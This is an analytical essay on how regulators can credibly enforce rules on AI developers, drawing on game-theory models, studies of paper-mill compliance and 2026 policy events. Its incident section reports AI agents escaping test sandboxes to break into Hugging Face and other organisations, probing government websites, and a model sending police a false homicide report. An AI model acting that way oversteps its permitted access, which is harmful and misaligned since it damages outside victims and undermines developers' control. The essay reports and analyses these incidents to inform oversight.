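Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and the fine for a breach is $50 million. The inspection happens after the developer has complied or evaded, so it can't change that choice. The fine only moves money from the developer to the treasury. An agency that cares about society as a whole therefore skips the inspection to save the $1 million. A developer that expects this will evade, even if the fine is raised to $500 million.

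This problem is smaller for a regulator that tests AI models before their release, because the tests may reveal a hazard in time to prevent harm. The regulator will be more tempted to skip checks on past conduct, such as whether a company ran last year's tests at full strength.

If the game is repeated, the agency may inspect now so that firms expect it to inspect later. Franckx found that if the game lasts long enough, the agency can get almost perfect compliance this way, however unlikely firms first thought an inspection was.

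### How a small doubt becomes a reputation

The reasoning comes from Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), who studied an established company that threatens to fight any rival entering its market. Fighting is expensive, so rivals should ignore the threat. But if they think there is even a small chance that the company enjoys fighting, a company that doesn't can gain by pretending that it does.

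The same logic works for a regulator. Suppose a different developer decides in each round whether to evade. A developer that evades gains 1 if the regulator lets it off and loses 1 if the regulator acts, so it complies when it thinks the chance of action is above 50 per cent. A tough regulator always acts. An ordinary one would rather not act, but would do so to prevent an evasion in the next round. Developers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator is tough.

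In the last round, an ordinary regulator does not punish evasion because there are no later developers to deter. The last developer therefore complies only if it thinks the regulator is more than 50 per cent likely to be tough.

In the round before, an ordinary regulator sometimes acts against an evader, because letting one off would reveal that it isn't tough. In equilibrium, it acts just often enough that each action raises its reputation for toughness to 50 per cent. This means half of all actions come from tough regulators, so the total chance of action is twice the chance that the regulator is tough. A developer in this round complies if the chance that the regulator is tough is above 25 per cent, which puts the chance of action above 50 per cent.

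The figure halves again with each earlier round, to 12.5 per cent with three rounds left and 6.25 per cent with four. Since developers began at 10 per cent, they comply whenever at least four rounds remain. Over 20 rounds, the first 17 developers comply and the ordinary regulator never has to act against them. If developers began at only 1 per cent, they would still comply whenever at least seven rounds remained.

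If the developer is slightly unsure what type of regulator it faces, that doubt can stop cooperation from unravelling backwards from a known final round. But Franckx found that the outcome with reputation doesn't converge to the outcome with perfect commitment. This is a reason to want a legal duty to inspect as well.

### Developers that can test the regulator

Özdoğan and Barlo (2021), in *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation*, asked whether such a reputation can secure good behaviour for ever. In their theoretical model, a diligent regulator detects dishonest conduct with probability *β*, and a lazy one never does. A dishonest firm gains *g* if it gets away with it and pays *l* if it doesn't. It behaves honestly when it thinks the chance that the regulator is the tough type, which is always diligent, is above

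*g* / (*β*(*g* + *l*)).

In one example, *β* is 3/4 and *g*/(*g* + *l*) is 2/3, which puts the threshold at 8/9, or about 89 per cent. The regulator's reputation starts at 50 per cent. Each detection multiplies it by 9/8, so the regulator needs five in a row to pass the threshold. Each dishonest act the regulator misses cuts its reputation by a quarter, which takes three more detections to recover.

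The outcome then depends on how far ahead firms look. If each firm cares only about the current round, every firm behaves honestly once the regulator has passed the threshold. Audits would find no violations, so nobody learns that the regulator has stopped auditing. Its reputation lasts forever without further audits, so a patient regulator is willing to do the work of building it.

This fails when the regulator faces the same patient firm in every round. Özdoğan and Barlo assume that the firm occasionally misbehaves, however rarely. Only the firm knows when it has misbehaved, and each time nothing happens, it becomes more confident that the regulator isn't looking. The regulator can't see this confidence growing, so it can't respond to it. Özdoğan and Barlo prove that good behaviour can't last if both sides are patient enough.

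Large AI developers resemble this patient firm much more than a stream of short-sighted ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its regulator is diligent, and that a diligent regulator would notice three in ten minor omissions. Over two years, the developer submits ten reports that each leave out a small test, and nobody objects. A diligent regulator would miss all ten only about 3 per cent of the time, so the developer's confidence in its diligence falls to about 20 per cent, though the regulator may believe that its reputation is intact.

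A developer can test the regulator without meaning to. Companies make honest mistakes, and when the regulator overlooks one, they learn as much as they would from a deliberate test. The patience that makes a developer a reliable partner under tit for tat also gives it time to find out how closely the regulator is watching.

An AI regulator can't stop inspecting after it has earned a reputation for being strict. Auditing earlier years helps it keep that reputation, because even after ten undetected omissions, a developer can't be sure that a later audit won't find them.

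### Deterrence that outlasts a conviction

Firms often behave better for a while after a conviction, even when the enforcement campaign that led to it is over. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) explains this by the cost of starting to inspect. Its example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which had to pay for a new forensics laboratory, experts and equipment when it began to pursue large companies over privacy in the late 2000s.

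In one theoretical model, a regulator that values convictions faces a new firm each round, and firms learn only about convictions. Suppose a conviction is worth 10 to the regulator, an inspection costs 1, and restarting inspections after a pause costs another 2. A regulator that considers only the current round will find restarting worthwhile if the chance of an offence is at least 30 per cent, and continuing worthwhile if it is at least 10 per cent. Firms that believe the regulator is inactive therefore offend 30 per cent of the time. After a conviction, firms know the regulator was inspecting and can continue without the restart cost, so offending falls to about 10 per cent.

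As rounds pass without another conviction, firms begin to suspect that the regulator has stopped, and offending rises again. Without the start-up cost, a conviction would have no lasting effect.

If the regulator cares only about preventing offences, the same cycle is possible, but so is an equilibrium in which it never inspects, because firms would ignore a conviction.

Testing AI models takes a lot of preparation. Britain's AISI, for example, spent five months on one simulated network. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a regulator's intentions from whether the regulator has kept its specialists and equipment in place. If a government lets its testing team disperse between major releases, it loses the tests and some of its ability to deter developers.

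### What one fine does to other firms

The best measurement of how a regulator's reputation affects compliance comes from American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used records from 1988 to 1996 for 217 large mills in 23 jurisdictions. The mills had to report their monthly discharges of two common pollutants, oxygen-depleting waste and suspended solids. In that time the mills committed 423 violations, and the authorities carried out 2,132 inspections, took 44 formal actions short of a fine, and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

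Shimshack and Ward estimated how a mill's chance of exceeding its limits in a given month depended on whether the authority had fined anyone in the state during the past year and whether it had fined that mill in particular. They controlled for the season, the mill's size, local unemployment and lasting differences between states, and corrected for inspectors visiting the worst mills most often. Then, for each actual fine, they compared the expected number of violations with and without it.

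One additional fine on a mill cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Most of this drop came from the regulator's reputation, since the fine reduced violations by about 64 per cent at all mills in the state, and any extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. The shared effect fell to about 27 per cent in the second year, the kind of decay that Dilmé and Garrett's theory predicts.

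Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on violations. An additional inspection reduced violations, but far less than an additional fine did. Increasing the size of the fine by 1 per cent reduced violations by only 0.11 per cent.

The estimate rests on only 24 fines from eight authorities. If a state became tougher in several ways in the same year, the estimate for the fine might include the effects of the other changes. Because authorities fine mills after violations, the later decline might also have happened anyway. This is less of a worry, because bad spells faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Even a simple comparison shows 62 per cent fewer violations in years that followed a fine.

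The mills reported their own pollution, which is a harder problem because a fine might have led them to hide it. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, but this check would miss a mill that polluted less during the visit and underreported at other times. Employees who falsified reports risked prison, which probably kept most of them honest. The evidence that fines deter other firms is strong enough to act on, though the true reduction in violations could be well below two thirds.

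The result held with only nine or ten mills per jurisdiction, so it doesn't depend on a regulator overseeing hundreds of firms. A regulator of the leading AI developers has a similar number to oversee. But a mill's monthly figures showed whether it had broken its limits, while an AI regulator has to find the breach first. Developers' lawyers can also argue that a rival's case was different from their client's.

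A regulator's first sanction against an AI developer will influence other developers, so the regulator should choose the case with that in mind. By October 2026, the EU's AI Office had only asked companies for information, so developers had little evidence of how it would use its power to fine. If it first fined a company that had hidden an incident, others would learn to report theirs, but they would learn to keep quiet if it first fined a company that had come forward.

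### Promises the regulator may want to break

A regulator also has trouble committing to leniency for reasons beyond the ratchet effect. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) analyses a regulator that sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how clean the firm can be. The regulator can find out by inspecting, but it can't pay the firm. The firm can close or move away if the limit is too strict.

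If the regulator can bind itself completely, it inspects some firms at random and rewards those that told the truth with a looser limit than they need. After inspecting a firm, though, the regulator knows exactly how much the firm can bear and would prefer to set the strictest limit the firm will accept. A firm that expects this has no reason to value the promised reward. Ahmadzadeh shows that a regulator that cannot commit at all does best to stop inspecting at random and instead always inspect after certain reports and never after others.

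The regulator also does at least as well by committing only to the limits as by committing only to the inspections. It can announce that unless an inspection confirms a firm's claim to need a looser limit, the firm will face a limit it cannot meet. The firm would leave rather than accept that limit, so the regulator gains nothing unless it inspects. An AI law could similarly bar any relaxed timetable until the regulator has examined the model. However, the theoretical model assumes that an inspection reveals everything, which no test of an AI model does.

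Whether a regulator keeps an informal promise depends on how much it values the future. Suppose it has promised not to prosecute a developer for incidents the developer reports. Breaking the promise would bring political credit worth 5, but the developer would stop reporting, and its reports are worth 2 a year. If the regulator values each year at 0.8 of the year before (*w* = 0.8), the lost reports are worth 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 8, so it keeps its promise. A 50 per cent chance each year that new leadership will drop the scheme reduces *w* to 0.4. The lost reports are then worth only about 1.3, so the regulator prosecutes.

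Publicity can make the promise believable again. If prosecuting one developer would lead four others to stop reporting too, the regulator would lose reports worth 10 a year. Even with *w* at 0.4, those reports are worth 6.7 today, which is more than the regulator would gain by prosecuting. Ahmadzadeh likewise suggests that dealing with several firms can help a regulator keep its promises, and that political pressure is one reason it may break them.

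If a regulator is lenient in secret, other developers can't see that it treats those who report problems more gently than those who hide them. It would do better to publish its decisions not to act, with enough of its reasons to make this clear.

### The American testing centre

By these standards, the United States made its AI testing centre less believable in 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that this sum had not changed in three years. A bill in Congress would double it, but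 its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

The centre's leadership changed even faster than the models it tests. In April, the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent director. A developer that had received an assurance from either director in the spring would have had to ask by August whether anyone would still honour it.

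Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. The centre kept testing models privately. But it has no power to punish developers, so publicity was their main reason to fear it. Without published reports, other developers also can't see how the centre treats a company that cooperates.

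In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the agency's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, the Associated Press found that staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Cairncross lost his job later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

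Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a testing centre with access to the president can make a more frightening threat than an obscure office in the Commerce Department, but only if the president wants to carry it out.

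Promises are likely to lose more credibility than threats. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon. Even if the centre's tests played no part, a developer now has to consider whether what it tells the testers in confidence could reach officials it is in dispute with. An independent centre with a legal duty of confidentiality could reassure developers more than any individual official could.

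OpenAI lobbied to protect the centre and increase its funding. This suggests that developers see some value in a competent tester, but they may also prefer a civilian body without legal powers to the security agencies that could replace it.

Government access to developers' models remains voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the June order invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and that the order rules out compulsory licensing.

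A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency. The agency would have 30 days for a review, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This makes the promise of a prompt decision much more credible, because the government loses its say over the release if it is late. However, an agency without enough testers would end up letting dangerous models through.

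### The dispute over British tests

A regulator can lose a developer's cooperation because of another government, even when the regulator has done nothing wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a report that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

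The reason has some merit, because a model that finds unknown security flaws is more dangerous when more people have access to it. Under the June order, an American review was already expected before other partners got access. But AISI had spent three years earning the companies' consent, and those relationships couldn't protect it from a request by the companies' own government. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its trusted relationships still let it test a range of the most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra before its release.

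The request also made developers' conduct harder to interpret. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. When Washington has asked for silence, sincere and evasive developers alike will withhold the model, so a refusal that might normally make a regulator suspicious doesn't help tell them apart.

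On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times, which carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said that neither the companies nor the president's representatives had immediately responded. If the report is right, the interruption lasted only weeks. But AISI and the developers now know that it can happen again, so each can place less value on the next round. A published agreement between the US and British governments on when AISI gets access would restore more confidence than an unexplained reversal.

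### When users and journalists judge the regulator

Public opinion can give a regulator a reason to do its job even when no law does. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to model users who decide whether to trust AI products, developers who decide whether to make them safe, and regulators who decide whether to pay for effective oversight. In this model, regulators without an incentive to oversee developers save the money, and both safety and trust disappear.

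Researchers have examined two remedies. Governments can reward regulators that do well, which produces some safe development and some trust if the product isn't too risky for its users. Users can also make their trust depend on how good the regulator is, which works as long as effective regulation doesn't cost too much.

The second remedy requires users to know which regulators are good. Suppose effective oversight takes resources worth 2 units to a regulator and earns it public support worth 5 if all users notice. If only 30 per cent of users can tell good regulators from bad ones, the support is worth 1.5, and the regulator has no incentive to provide effective oversight. It gains from doing so only if more than 40 per cent can tell. Few people can evaluate a test of an AI model's hacking skills, so most would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

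*Media and Responsible AI Governance* (Balabanova and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which commentators can investigate developers or regulators, and users can follow their advice. Good commentary can partly replace official regulation where there isn't any, but investigation costs money, so commentators need a reason to do it well. Journalists also need material to investigate. AISI gave them some in 2026 by publishing its results, but the American centre left its own unpublished.

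Buscemi and colleagues (2025) had AI language models play the users, developers and regulators, instead of agents that follow simple rules. *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* reports that the language models trusted less and defected more than the theory predicts. Rewards for regulators worked when users trusted fully, but conditional trust, the remedy that Alalawi and colleagues favoured, could make cooperation worse. The amount of trust also depended on which language model the researchers used.

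That last result limits what we can conclude from the others. If replacing one company's language model with another's changes the outcome, the experiment partly measures how the models were trained. The agents had no budget to protect or voters to please, and they may have read about similar games in their training data. The students in the enforcement leverage experiment at least earned real money.

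Simulated agents can still expose a weakness in a theory. If conditional trust fails among agents that misjudge each other's intentions, it might also fail among people who make the same mistake. But a regulator should want to see this failure in records of real users or officials before changing its policy. The paper mills are far better evidence of how companies respond to a fine.

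## Responding to a suspected breach

Before punishing a suspected breach, a regulator has to decide whether one occurred. It may have misread a report, or the developer may have broken a promise by accident. A regulator that follows tit for tat makes no allowance for either mistake, because it responds to any apparent evasion with strict treatment in the next round.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

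Suppose a regulator and a developer both play tit for tat. The developer reports an incident on time, but the report reaches the wrong official. The regulator thinks the developer kept quiet and becomes strict, so the developer withholds its next report. The two then take turns retaliating until another mistake either restores cooperation or makes both of them defect at once.

Suppose the firm and the agency each copy the other's previous move, but err independently at the same small rate. The firm's first move starts a chain of copies that alternates between the two sides, and the agency's first move starts another. Each error switches a chain from cooperation to defection or back, so in the long run each chain spends half its rounds in cooperation and half in defection. Because the chains are independent, each of the four combinations of moves occurs a quarter of the time. *Chaos and unpredictability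 in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) notes that once such errors are possible, the starting state makes no difference in the long run. A history of goodwill therefore doesn't protect cooperation indefinitely.

With Scholz's payoffs, the factory's average cost rises from $2 million a year to (2 + 4 + 1 + 3)/4, or $2.5 million. The agency's average result falls from 100 tons to (100 + 125 + 50 + 75)/4, or 87.5 tons.

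A lower error rate only delays the decline in cooperation. If each side errs with probability *e*, its chance of cooperating in round *n* is (1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*n*)/2. At an error rate of 5 per cent, that chance falls to 67 per cent by the tenth round, or two and a half years if the developer brings a new model every quarter. At 1 per cent, the same fall takes about 52 rounds, or 13 years. Dated receipts and clear reporting forms are cheap ways to reduce errors.

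### Forgiving, making amends and punishing for a while

One remedy is to overlook some apparent defections. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. An isolated error then does no harm, but a firm that knows the rule can evade every other year. It would pay an average of $1.5 million a year instead of $2 million, and the agency would remove an average of 75 tons a year, no more than in permanent conflict.

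Generous tit for tat avoids this by forgiving at random. How much it can forgive depends on how much the firm gains by evading. In the factory example, evading saves the firm $1 million now, and strict treatment costs it $2 million next year, which is equivalent to $1.6 million today when *w* is 0.8. If the agency forgives a share *g* of evasions, the firm's expected loss is $1.6 million × (1 − *g*), which exceeds the $1 million saving as long as *g* is below 37.5 per cent. If the agency misreads 5 per cent of what it sees, the limit drops to about 31 per cent.

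Suppose both sides err 5 per cent of the time and the agency forgives 30 per cent of apparent evasions. The firm then complies in 78 per cent of rounds instead of 50. Its average cost falls to $2.16 million, and the agency removes 94 tons. A regulator can forgive least, however, when competition is close. In the race described earlier, evading saves the developer $1.5 million, and even a regulator that makes no errors can forgive only 6 per cent of apparent evasions.

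The party that made the mistake can also end the feud by accepting its punishment without retaliating. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared this "contrite" version of tit for tat with the generous one. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation even faster once players had adapted.

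A contrite developer that misses a deadline accepts one round of extra checks and keeps reporting. This works only if both sides agree on who was at fault. They don't agree in the case of the misdirected message, because the developer thinks it has nothing to make amends for. An evasive developer can also pose as a contrite one by alternating between cheating and making amends.

If the regulator sees a bad result but can't tell whether a breach or bad luck caused it, it can punish for a fixed period and then resume cooperation. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) develops this idea for cartels. Each member sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from cheating. The members cooperate until the price falls below a trigger, compete for several periods, and then return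 to cooperation.

Suppose the factory's pollution readings look bad 10 per cent of the time if it complies and 60 per cent if it evades, and the agency has no other evidence. With *w* at 0.8, each bad reading has to lead to five years of conflict to deter evasion. A compliant firm gets a bad reading once in ten cooperative years on average, so it spends a third of its time in conflict. The agency knows that all of these punishments are mistakes, but if it let the firm off, the threat of conflict would no longer deter anyone.

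Better evidence allows much shorter punishments. If the readings looked bad 5 per cent of the time for a compliant firm and 90 per cent for an evasive one, two years of conflict would be enough to deter evasion, and a compliant firm would spend only 9 per cent of its time in conflict.

Permanent punishment does worst when errors are common. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) simulated games in which players can revise their choices until a deadline. With errors, payoffs under permanent retaliation fell drastically as the games grew longer, while payoffs under limited retaliation stayed fairly stable. People may still find it hard to stop punishing. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in an experiment and found that permanent price wars described the behaviour better than temporary ones. A regulator that means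 a punishment to be temporary should announce its end date at the start.

### Punishing only after a test

A regulator can also keep cooperating until bad luck no longer plausibly explains the developer's record. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) analyse players who continuously test whether the other side is keeping the agreement and punish permanently once the evidence of a breach is strong enough. They compare this with anti-doping rules, under which authorities track an athlete's biological measurements over time and impose sanctions when clean conduct is a sufficiently unlikely explanation for them.

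A regulator using any such test will sometimes punish a sincere developer and sometimes miss an evasive one. Suppose that sincere developers file 10 per cent of their incident reports late, evasive developers file 60 per cent late, and the regulator judges each developer on five reports.

| Rule | Sincere developers punished | Evasive developers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Punish if at least one report is late | 41% | 1% |
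| Punish if at least two are late | 8% | 9% |
| Punish if at least three are late | 1% | 32% |

More reports would reduce both errors. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a strategy that compares the number of unprovoked defections with the number that errors alone would produce. Out of 40 reports, a sincere developer would file about four late, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Six late reports would be unremarkable, but ten would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number.

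The risk of a mistaken punishment also grows with each batch of reports. A regulator that applied the strictest standard in the table to 20 successive batches of five reports would have a 16 per cent chance of wrongly punishing a sincere developer at least once.

Capitaine and colleagues offer two designs. The first keeps the chance of ever punishing by mistake below a chosen limit, however long the relationship lasts, but it protects only against a party that cheats in the same way throughout. The second tests in batches and handles any pattern of cheating, but it doesn't limit the risk of mistaken punishment over the whole relationship. A developer could behave well for a year and then cheat during a race, so a regulator probably needs the second design, along with a way to reverse mistaken punishments.

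Waiting for evidence also gives an evasive developer more time to profit. With *w* at 0.8, the agency in the factory example had about three years to discover evasion, assuming it made no false accusations. If its test has a 5 per cent chance of punishing a compliant firm, honest conduct is worth less to the firm. Under Capitaine and colleagues' theorem, the time limit for discovering evasion then falls from 3.1 years to 2.7, with the firm's worst outcome scored as zero.

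### What a late report reveals

A regulator can use the timing of each report as evidence of whether a developer is sincere or evasive. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a developer is sincere, and that sincere developers again report late 10 per cent of the time and evasive ones 60 per cent. If 100 such developers each file one report, the 80 sincere developers file 8 late reports and the 20 evasive ones file 12. Only 8 of the 20 late reports come from sincere developers, so a late report lowers the regulator's estimate that the developer is sincere to 40 per cent. Of the 80 prompt reports, 72 come from sincere developers, so a prompt report raises the estimate to 90 per cent. A second late report after the first would lower it from 40 to 10 per cent.

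These figures assume the developer knew about the incident in time. If a breach was hard to notice, sincere developers might report late half the time and evasive ones 80 per cent of the time. A late report would then lower the regulator's belief that the developer is sincere only to 71 per cent.

A prompt report can be just as uninformative when a victim or a journalist is about to expose the incident, because an evasive developer then also has good reason to come forward. If an evasive developer would report 80 per cent of the time in such cases, a prompt report raises the regulator's belief that the developer is not evasive only from 80 to 82 per cent.

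### Four incidents in 2026

Four incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how hard it is to interpret a delay.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | To Hugging Face on 20 July, to the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | During tests going back to April | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | September |
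| An Anthropic model sent police a false report of a homicide | July | October |

OpenAI was fastest in the Hugging Face case, but the victim had discovered the attack first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

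According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring alert led its staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its likely role that day and told the public the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the first contact to 16 July. The difference is trivial here, but it shows why an investigator should ask for the original messages.

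OpenAI made this report almost as soon as it understood what had happened. That promptness is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the address of an OpenAI server. Even an evasive developer would probably have expected to be exposed within days.

The longer delay was inside OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the evaluation, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another at that stage, and concedes that some early signals could have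 led it to respond sooner.

This looks much more like poor internal communication than concealment, although the account is OpenAI's own. Even so, if a regulator starts the reporting deadline only when senior managers understand an incident, a company has a reason to keep them uninformed. The deadline should start when any employee responsible for the system first sees a serious warning sign.

Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's public statement. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an evaluation, which gave Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and traces the faulty tests back to April.

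Anthropic's gap of more than three months looks bad beside OpenAI's nine days, but a regulator would have to know when Anthropic noticed the breaches. If staff saw them in April and waited, the delay is strong evidence against the company. If they found them by searching old records after the news from Hugging Face, the company volunteered something it might have kept quiet, and deserves more credit than OpenAI does for its confession. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems. One company's admission may make the next one's less damaging, because the next company no longer stands out.

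The two later cases affected public bodies. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' activity on US government sites. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) relays reports that an Anthropic model sent the false homicide report to Philadelphia police in July and that Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. It also cites Ars Technica as noting that both companies delayed telling the authorities about some incidents.

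When a model sends the police a false report, the developer should act faster than it would for a flaw in a test environment. Officers may respond to the report within minutes, so the developer should alert them without waiting to work out why the model sent it.

### What governments did

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. CBS News later reported that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about possible violations of consumer protection law. According to Infobae, each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against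 either company.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the records showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, a developer can't excuse a breach by blaming a rogue agent. But an instruction to solve a test is different from an instruction to break into another company, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff told the systems to do that.

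The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. METR's records could help the FTC check the companies' accounts. But if developers conclude that working with an evaluator creates evidence for a prosecutor, they may give the next evaluator less access.

A White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. The order makes late reports easier to interpret, since a sincere developer has less excuse for one, but first reports will also contain more mistakes. In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and it added details about other affected accounts a week later. A regulator that punished developers for correcting their first reports would give them a reason to delay those reports until their lawyers were certain.

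American states acted separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general had since issued a subpoena.

The European Commission, which is considering formal proceedings, sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

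It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers disputed its reach. The Next Web explained that the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, whereas an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI did not describe as pre-release. People familiar with the matter, cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, said the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

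Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, neither the FTC nor the Commission had sanctioned anyone for it. Five months is a reasonable time for establishing what happened.

### An order of response

A regulator that suspects a breach should contain it before deciding who was to blame. If a two-week halt would cost the developer $5 million and a continuing breach would do $100 million of damage, the halt is worthwhile whenever the chance that the breach is continuing is above 5 per cent. The halt should have an end date, and the regulator should describe it as a precaution so that the developer has no reason to treat it as an accusation and retaliate. OpenAI began its own containment on 20 July by stopping the evaluation, but did not halt all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July.

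The regulator should then establish the facts, first by ordering the company to preserve its records. Four dates matter most: when the event happened, when anyone at the company first saw a sign of it, when someone there understood it, and when the company told those affected. The regulator should get these dates from original logs and messages and check them against the victim's records. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Full publication could expose security flaws, but a regulator could receive the records in confidence.

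The gaps between those dates help distinguish accident from concealment. A long gap between the event and the first sign suggests weak monitoring. If the first sign came early but nobody understood it, as at OpenAI, the company has a problem passing warnings on. Only a gap between understanding the breach and reporting it is direct evidence of concealment, though the company may have been checking its facts or waiting for a victim to close a security hole. Altered records, or a story that changes only when new evidence appears, would be much stronger evidence of concealment.

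The sanction should follow from that distinction. For a prompt report of a genuine accident, repairs and compensation may be enough. Ignored warnings justify a fine or a move to the stricter inspection group, and deliberate concealment justifies the sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Suppose the regulator would lose 60 by imposing a heavy sanction on a sincere developer, mostly because others would stop reporting, and 20 by letting an evasive developer off. If, after one late report, the regulator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the developer is sincere, the heavy sanction has an expected loss of 0.4 × 60, or 24, against 0.6 × 20, or 12, for holding back. The regulator should therefore inspect more closely instead. If a second late report lowers that chance to 10 per cent, the expected losses are 6 and 18, and in this example the regulator should impose the heavy sanction.

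When the regulator sanctions a developer, it should explain in the same letter how the developer can regain trust. In the illustration, three prompt reports in a row would raise the regulator's belief from 40 per cent to 60, then 77, then 88. But an evasive developer that knows it is on probation will promptly report whatever the regulator would have discovered anyway. A better condition is for an outside evaluator to pick incidents at random from the company's logs and compare the date someone first noticed each one with the date the company reported it. If the dates match for, say, two quarters, the developer goes back to ordinary inspections.
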